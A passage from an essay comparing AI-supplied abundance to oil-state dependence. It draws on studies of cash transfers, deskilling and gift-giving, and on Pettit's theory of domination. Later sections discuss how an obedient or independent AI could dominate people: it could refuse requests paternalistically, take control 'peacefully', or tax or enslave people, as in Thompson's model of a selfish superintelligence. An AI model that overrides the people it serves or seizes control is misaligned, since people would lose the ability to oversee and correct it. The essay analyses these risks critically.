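But dependence can also harm relationships. Caren's mother-in-law insulted her almost daily while they shared a house, and treated her with more respect after the money let Caren leave. Many people stay with a cruel relative or employer only because they cannot afford to go. An income that nobody could take away would let them leave, so the relationships that remained would be ones people had chosen.

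The Kenyan trial offers a little evidence on whether money makes neighbours less involved with each other. Egger and colleagues found that the balance between what recipients gave other households and what they got from them hardly changed. But the balance could stay the same even if recipients both gave and got less. The payments also amounted to about nine months' spending, so recipients knew they might need their neighbours again after a bad harvest.

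Stronger evidence that people benefit from being useful comes from refugees in Bangladesh who had few chances to work. In a study that Orkin and Ridley review, a paid job improved refugees' mental health four times as much as the same amount of money alone. The benefit may have come from feeling needed, or from having company and something to do. A sports club might provide company and activity, but the feeling of being needed would be harder to replace, because people can tell when a task exists only to keep them busy.

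Littlejohn thinks people depend on each other even more for love and attention than for material things. If machines grew all the food, people would still need love and attention, and might have more time to give them to each other. Parents would still matter to their children, and friends to each other. People whose main contact with others came through work would be most at risk.

### If AI income reaches some countries first

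AI income may reach some people well before others. In December 2025, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned that AI could widen the gap between countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people in some high-income countries used AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the Asia-Pacific region, expects inequality between countries to rise after 50 years of convergence, according to Arise News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between developed and developing countries*. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) compares the risk to the Industrial Revolution, which left many regions behind.

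These figures measure who uses AI, not who earns income from it. Nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users lived in developing countries, but ownership could remain unequal even if usage became equal. UNDP says divergence is "not inevitable" if countries invest in people, digital infrastructure and sound regulation.

The faster AI makes the early countries grow, the further behind a delay would leave the others. Suppose one country is ten times as rich per person as another, and both would grow by 3% a year without AI. AI then raises annual growth by 2 percentage points, roughly the gain that UNDP thinks possible, but reaches the poorer country ten years late. By then the richer country will be about 12 times as rich, and that ratio will stop rising. If AI raises growth by 20 points instead, the richer country will be about 59 times as rich.

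People in a country that received AI abundance late would again feel behind a richer world, which they would see on their phones, but they might not have the same chance to move there. Kuwait admits migrants because it needs their work, and they can send part of their wages home. A country whose machines did everything would have no economic reason to admit migrants, so poorer countries could lose both a way out for their people and a source of income.

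People in countries that adopted AI late would still know how to farm, teach and repair things without it, so other countries could turn to them for help in an emergency. Late adopters could also watch what happened to children and elections in the countries that went first, and adopt AI more carefully. But they would need enough independence to refuse or delay it, which would be difficult if their income already came from the companies and governments that supplied it.

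## Whether a giver that can think and choose makes the gift more or less harmful

Human donors try to set terms for the people they help, see what the money does to them and hold some back for their own good, none of which an oil field can do. But no aid agency can follow how each recipient is getting on. An AI system that supplied a family's food, lessons and medical care could know the family far better than any aid official. Whether that would make the gift safer depends partly on who decides how the system uses its knowledge.

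### Obedient and independent AI

An obedient AI system gives what its owners want on their terms, so the giver is the company, government or public that owns it. An independent system decides what to give and on what terms, so the system is the giver. Suppose a system refuses to write a pupil's essay. If it is obedient, somebody chose that rule, perhaps a school board, and parents who object can try to replace the board. They can only try to persuade an independent system.

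Real systems may fall somewhere between obedient and independent, because an obedient system has to decide more for itself when its orders are vague. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) distinguishes agents that can work out a plan for almost any situation from agents that have ready-made plans for a few, such as a team of lifeguards who know what to do if a swimmer gets cramp. An AI system that only followed ready-made plans would leave the decisions to whoever wrote them. But owners may tell a more capable system just to keep people healthy, and it would then have to decide how hard to press a smoker to quit.

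### What a giver could do about lost skills

When people in an oil state lose a skill, they may not notice until they need it. An AI giver could notice much sooner, because it would be working beside them or in their place. It could then teach them the task instead of doing it for them.

An experiment published in 2025 suggests that this can work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot that would give them the answers, some used a tutoring version that gave hints based on their teachers' advice, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor did about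 as well as that group.

The tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not leave pupils better at mathematics than books had. It was also obedient, giving hints because teachers and researchers had decided that it should. The experiment shows that a giver can protect a skill if somebody wants it to, but it does not show that an independent AI would choose to. It covered only a few lessons in one subject, and the pupils had exams to pass and jobs to prepare for. People who expected AI to provide for them all their lives would have less reason to put up with hints.

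Experienced workers can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. These doctors were still performing colonoscopies every week. In an economy of AI-delivered abundance they might not perform any, so they would probably lose more of their skill, though the loss would do little harm until the AI failed.

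A hospital could limit such losses by having doctors examine every tenth patient without the AI, which would then check their findings before the patient went home. A finance ministry that hands out oil money cannot do anything so precise.

The other hopeful idea is that a considerate giver would leave choices to people. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes a trial in Kenya that measured how much people valued a development programme, such as a gift of poultry, compared with cash, and then gave them one or the other at random. People who received the option they valued more were no better off and felt no more autonomous than those who received the other. Because nobody chose what they received, the trial did not test the effect of choosing. It is closer to an AI system guessing what people want and providing it, which may do little to make them feel in charge of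 their lives.

### Why Pettit thinks a kind master still dominates

The case for more harm rests on an idea of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has revived from ancient Rome. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that people are not free in a choice if somebody else controls it, even if that person never interferes. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to open doors, including doors a person does not want to go through. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close them.

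In Pettit's sense, an agent interferes with a person's choice if it removes an option, penalizes it, or deceives or manipulates the person about it. It dominates people if it can do this more or less at will in the choices that matter most in their society, such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even if he has never fired anyone, because they can voice those opinions only as long as he allows it.

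When an oil well runs dry, people lose income, but a natural obstacle like this does not dominate them because it does not subject them to anyone's will. The ruler who controls the oil money may well dominate them, so oil states already have this problem. With AI, the ruler's position would go to the owners if the AI is obedient, or to the AI itself if it is independent. Owners could use obedient AI to interfere in far more of people's lives than a finance ministry can.

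Pettit thinks you have reason to object if someone already has the power to interfere with you, however unlikely they are to use it. This is his reply to the objection that a kind agent's power hardly matters if the agent never uses it. He distinguishes existing power from power that someone might acquire later, which is only a risk and should worry you in proportion to its likelihood. By this reasoning, an independent AI that could cut off a town's food would already dominate the town, but a harmless system that might one day gain that power would not.

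Pettit is replying to another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, who thinks ranking below another person is the more serious wrong. Kolodny holds that only human beings can stand in that relation, since it makes little sense to call someone inferior to an organisation. If the same applies to AI, independent AI would not make anyone inferior in Kolodny's sense, but the owners of obedient AI might. Someone who minded inferiority most could therefore prefer depending on a machine to depending on a billionaire. Pettit answers that people in servitude mainly object to being at somebody's mercy, and a machine could have them at its mercy too.

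Governments also have enormous power over people, and Pettit does not want to abolish them. He wants citizens to share control of the government through elections, courts, a free press and a constitution that no faction can rewrite alone. Someone who loses out from a law should have reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile or indifferent will. The owners of obedient AI could meet this standard if the public could vote them out and courts could overrule them. Independent AI could meet it only if people could overrule the AI.

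### Whether friendliness could be enough

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and that people would try to please the AI in case it stopped treating them well.

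The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do what they asked, like a civil service. Sparrow accepts that this would be better, but argues that power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it must listen to people, and people can stop them if they remain unconvinced. Even if a superintelligence listened carefully, people might be unable to stop it.

Engineers might also try to make the AI incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, or that such a system would still count as an agent. Locking in its aims would also lock in its idea of what is good for people, which might differ from theirs. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

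Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also implies we should hope God does not exist, since a perfectly good God would have unlimited power over us too. Luck then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, but one that could act against them would stop it. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates us. On this view, we should want as much freedom as we can have while something wise and good is still able to stop us from doing terrible things. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

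*There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* calls this approach highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works, and even more problematic if we do not (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024).

Luck shows that other goods can outweigh freedom, but does not show that a friendly master leaves people free. Luck's example involves an atrocity, which could justify a power to stop atrocities but not a power over everyone's food and schooling. Parents' power normally ends when their children grow up, whereas an AI that provided for people throughout their lives might never give up its power. Luck does not claim that adults need an AI as children need parents, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

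### Gifts that people cannot return

A giver can also lower people's standing without threatening them. In his 1925 essay *The Gift*, the French sociologist Marcel Mauss argues that people in Polynesia, Melanesia and the American Northwest had a duty to give gifts, accept them and repay them. Someone who could not repay a gift lost standing. On the northwest coast, chiefs gave away or even destroyed so much property at feasts that rivals who could not match them lost rank.

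Mauss thought charity still wounds the people who receive it. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote the foreword to a later translation of his work, had worked for a charitable foundation, where new staff soon learnt that "the recipient does not like the giver, however cheerful he be".

People don't owe an oil field anything, but they might feel indebted for what an AI gives them. If the AI is obedient, they might feel indebted to its owners, who could expect votes or loyalty in return. If it is independent, they may have nothing it wants, and so no way to repay it. People gave first, though, since they built the AI and wrote much of what it learned from. They could regard its support as a return gift, like the help that grown children give their elderly parents. That would be harder for people born a century later, but they could see the support as an inheritance, which heirs rarely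 feel ashamed to accept.

How much an unreturned gift hurts may also depend on how well the recipient knows the giver. Ekeland (2021), in *COVID-19's ambiguous parcel*, studied a small rural township in South Africa where a local group handed out food during lockdown after the government failed to deliver the food it had promised. Residents who accepted help from people they knew risked public humiliation for being indebted to them. Depending on the government did not necessarily cause the same anxiety.

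This complicates the hopeful case. An AI system that paid everyone by a fixed rule, as a pension office does, might cause little shame, but it would not notice that a person was losing a skill. An attentive system would notice, but accepting its help might feel more like owing a neighbour a great deal.

A giver can make a gift less harmful by choosing its words carefully. The psychologist Catherine Thomas and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 565 people in poor districts of Nairobi, Kenya. According to *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2020), each person received cash with a message that it was meant to relieve poverty, empower the individual or empower the community. Nobody had to spend the money for the stated purpose. Recipients then chose between videos that taught business skills and videos that only entertained.

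Both empowerment messages made people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful of moving up in the world. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020) reports that Hazel Markus, one of the researchers, concluded that successful programmes need "messages that affirm dignity and agency". Stanford News (2020) adds that such language need not deter donors.

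The experiment was very different from lifelong support by a machine. Recipients got a single payment, reported their feelings straight away, and could realistically hope to use what they learned. A message that AI income would help people build a business would be false if machines ran every business better. An AI could also find the most encouraging words for each person, but Pettit would count those words as interference if they misled people.

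### Whether holding back is paternalism

Suppose a woman asks an independent AI to settle a quarrel with her brother, and it declines because it thinks she would benefit from settling it herself. The AI has put its view of her interests above her own view of them. Luck notes that Pettit considers such paternalism a clear case of domination. On that view, this kind of refusal, which was supposed to make an AI giver less harmful, would be part of the harm.

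*The Solved World* takes the objection further. The essay supports curing diseases and ending poverty, but argues that people also need to make decisions that can go wrong without anyone fixing the results for them. If a superintelligence deliberately left them some of these decisions, it would still have chosen which ones and how hard they should be. The essay calls the areas of life set aside in this way "enclosures", however large and comfortable they are.

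Some refusals to help are harmless, however. In Pettit's theory, an offer that people can reject adds to their options, which suggests that making no offer leaves their options unchanged. A neighbour who lets a man mend his own roof takes nothing from him. But if the only doctor in a town withheld treatment so that her patients would learn first aid, she would take away something they relied on. The charge of paternalism is therefore weak while people can manage without the AI, and becomes stronger as they come to depend on it.

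It also matters who asked for the restraint. The woman might have told the AI last year to make her try first, as a smoker asks a friend to hide the cigarettes. If she can cancel the instruction, perhaps after a day's delay, the AI is carrying out her decision when it refuses. A town could similarly vote to keep human teachers or to staff its own clinic. *The Solved World* doubts that people could set sensible limits for a system that understands the consequences better than they do. But a patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about medicine.

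The enclosure objection mostly fails if the AI is obedient and the law makes its owners respect such votes, because people have then drawn the boundaries themselves and can move them. The objection still applies if the AI is independent, because it may respect a vote only for as long as it agrees. This is true even of an independent AI that gives people everything they ask for, since it could stop whenever it liked.

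### Why a selfish superintelligence might hold back

The independent AI discussed so far has wanted to help, but Thompson models a superintelligence that does not care about people. In all four cases of the model, people produce something the AI wants, such as zinc, and it chooses the most efficient way to get it. Thompson removes people's protections one at a time. In one case, the AI may tax people instead of seizing everything, so that they keep producing.

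| People's position | What the AI does | Why it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft at an acceptable cost | Buys the zinc | Punishment would cost it more than paying |
| They cannot punish it, but can move production to a rival AI | Takes a little | People would leave if it took everything |
| They cannot punish it or leave | Taxes them | People would produce less if it took everything |
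| It has only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance | People produce only enough to live on until it pays |

The AI must also be patient enough in every case except the first. In the last case, for example, the AI pays now and receives the zinc later. Let E be what the trade is worth to it, I what it would gain by ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere, and β the value it places on later gains relative to immediate ones. It will pay if

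β ≥ I / E.

If the trade were worth 100 and ignoring people were worth 60, the AI would pay as long as β was at least 0.6. But if machines could make zinc so cheaply that the trade was worth only 50, the AI would not pay however patient it was, because β cannot exceed 1.

As with taxation, this reason for restraint would disappear in an economy of AI-delivered abundance, because people would have almost nothing to withhold. If they had forgotten how to farm, they might not even be able to produce enough to live on, so losing their skills would also take away their bargaining power.

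Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

Even where the model applies, a restrained AI would not respect people's right to govern themselves. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, and argues that a patient slave-owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. Such an owner would teach people to mine zinc but would have no reason to teach them to run a parliament. Thompson also thinks the AI might promise to limit its taxes, or to follow a fair procedure before taking anything, so that people would produce more. Those promises would give people some security, but the AI would set the terms and could break the promises once it stopped benefiting from them.

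A gloomier argument about control starts from the claim that people, individually and as a species, generally try to gain as much control over their surroundings as they can. A superintelligence would probably do the same, because control helps with almost any goal. The only good outcome would then be one in which it pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced this term in 2004 to mean, roughly, what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought more clearly. But if people want to control their own future, an AI that took control to satisfy their wishes would frustrate one of the most important of those wishes. Even a peaceful takeover that left everyone comfortable could therefore be dystopian.

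The premise that people would never willingly give up control rests more on intuition than on evidence. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015, "We want to be the family pet". People also give up control to surgeons and pilots, although they choose when to do so and can choose someone else next time.

The two arguments are compatible because Thompson gives reasons why a selfish AI might leave people alive and productive, while the argument about control concerns whether they would still steer their society. A patient superintelligence could keep everyone well fed while letting them decide nothing important. If it no longer needed human work, people's comfort would depend on whether it cared about them. A selfish AI would have no reason to make people less dependent on its goodwill, but one that cared about them could do so by helping them build farms and power stations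 that it could not shut down.
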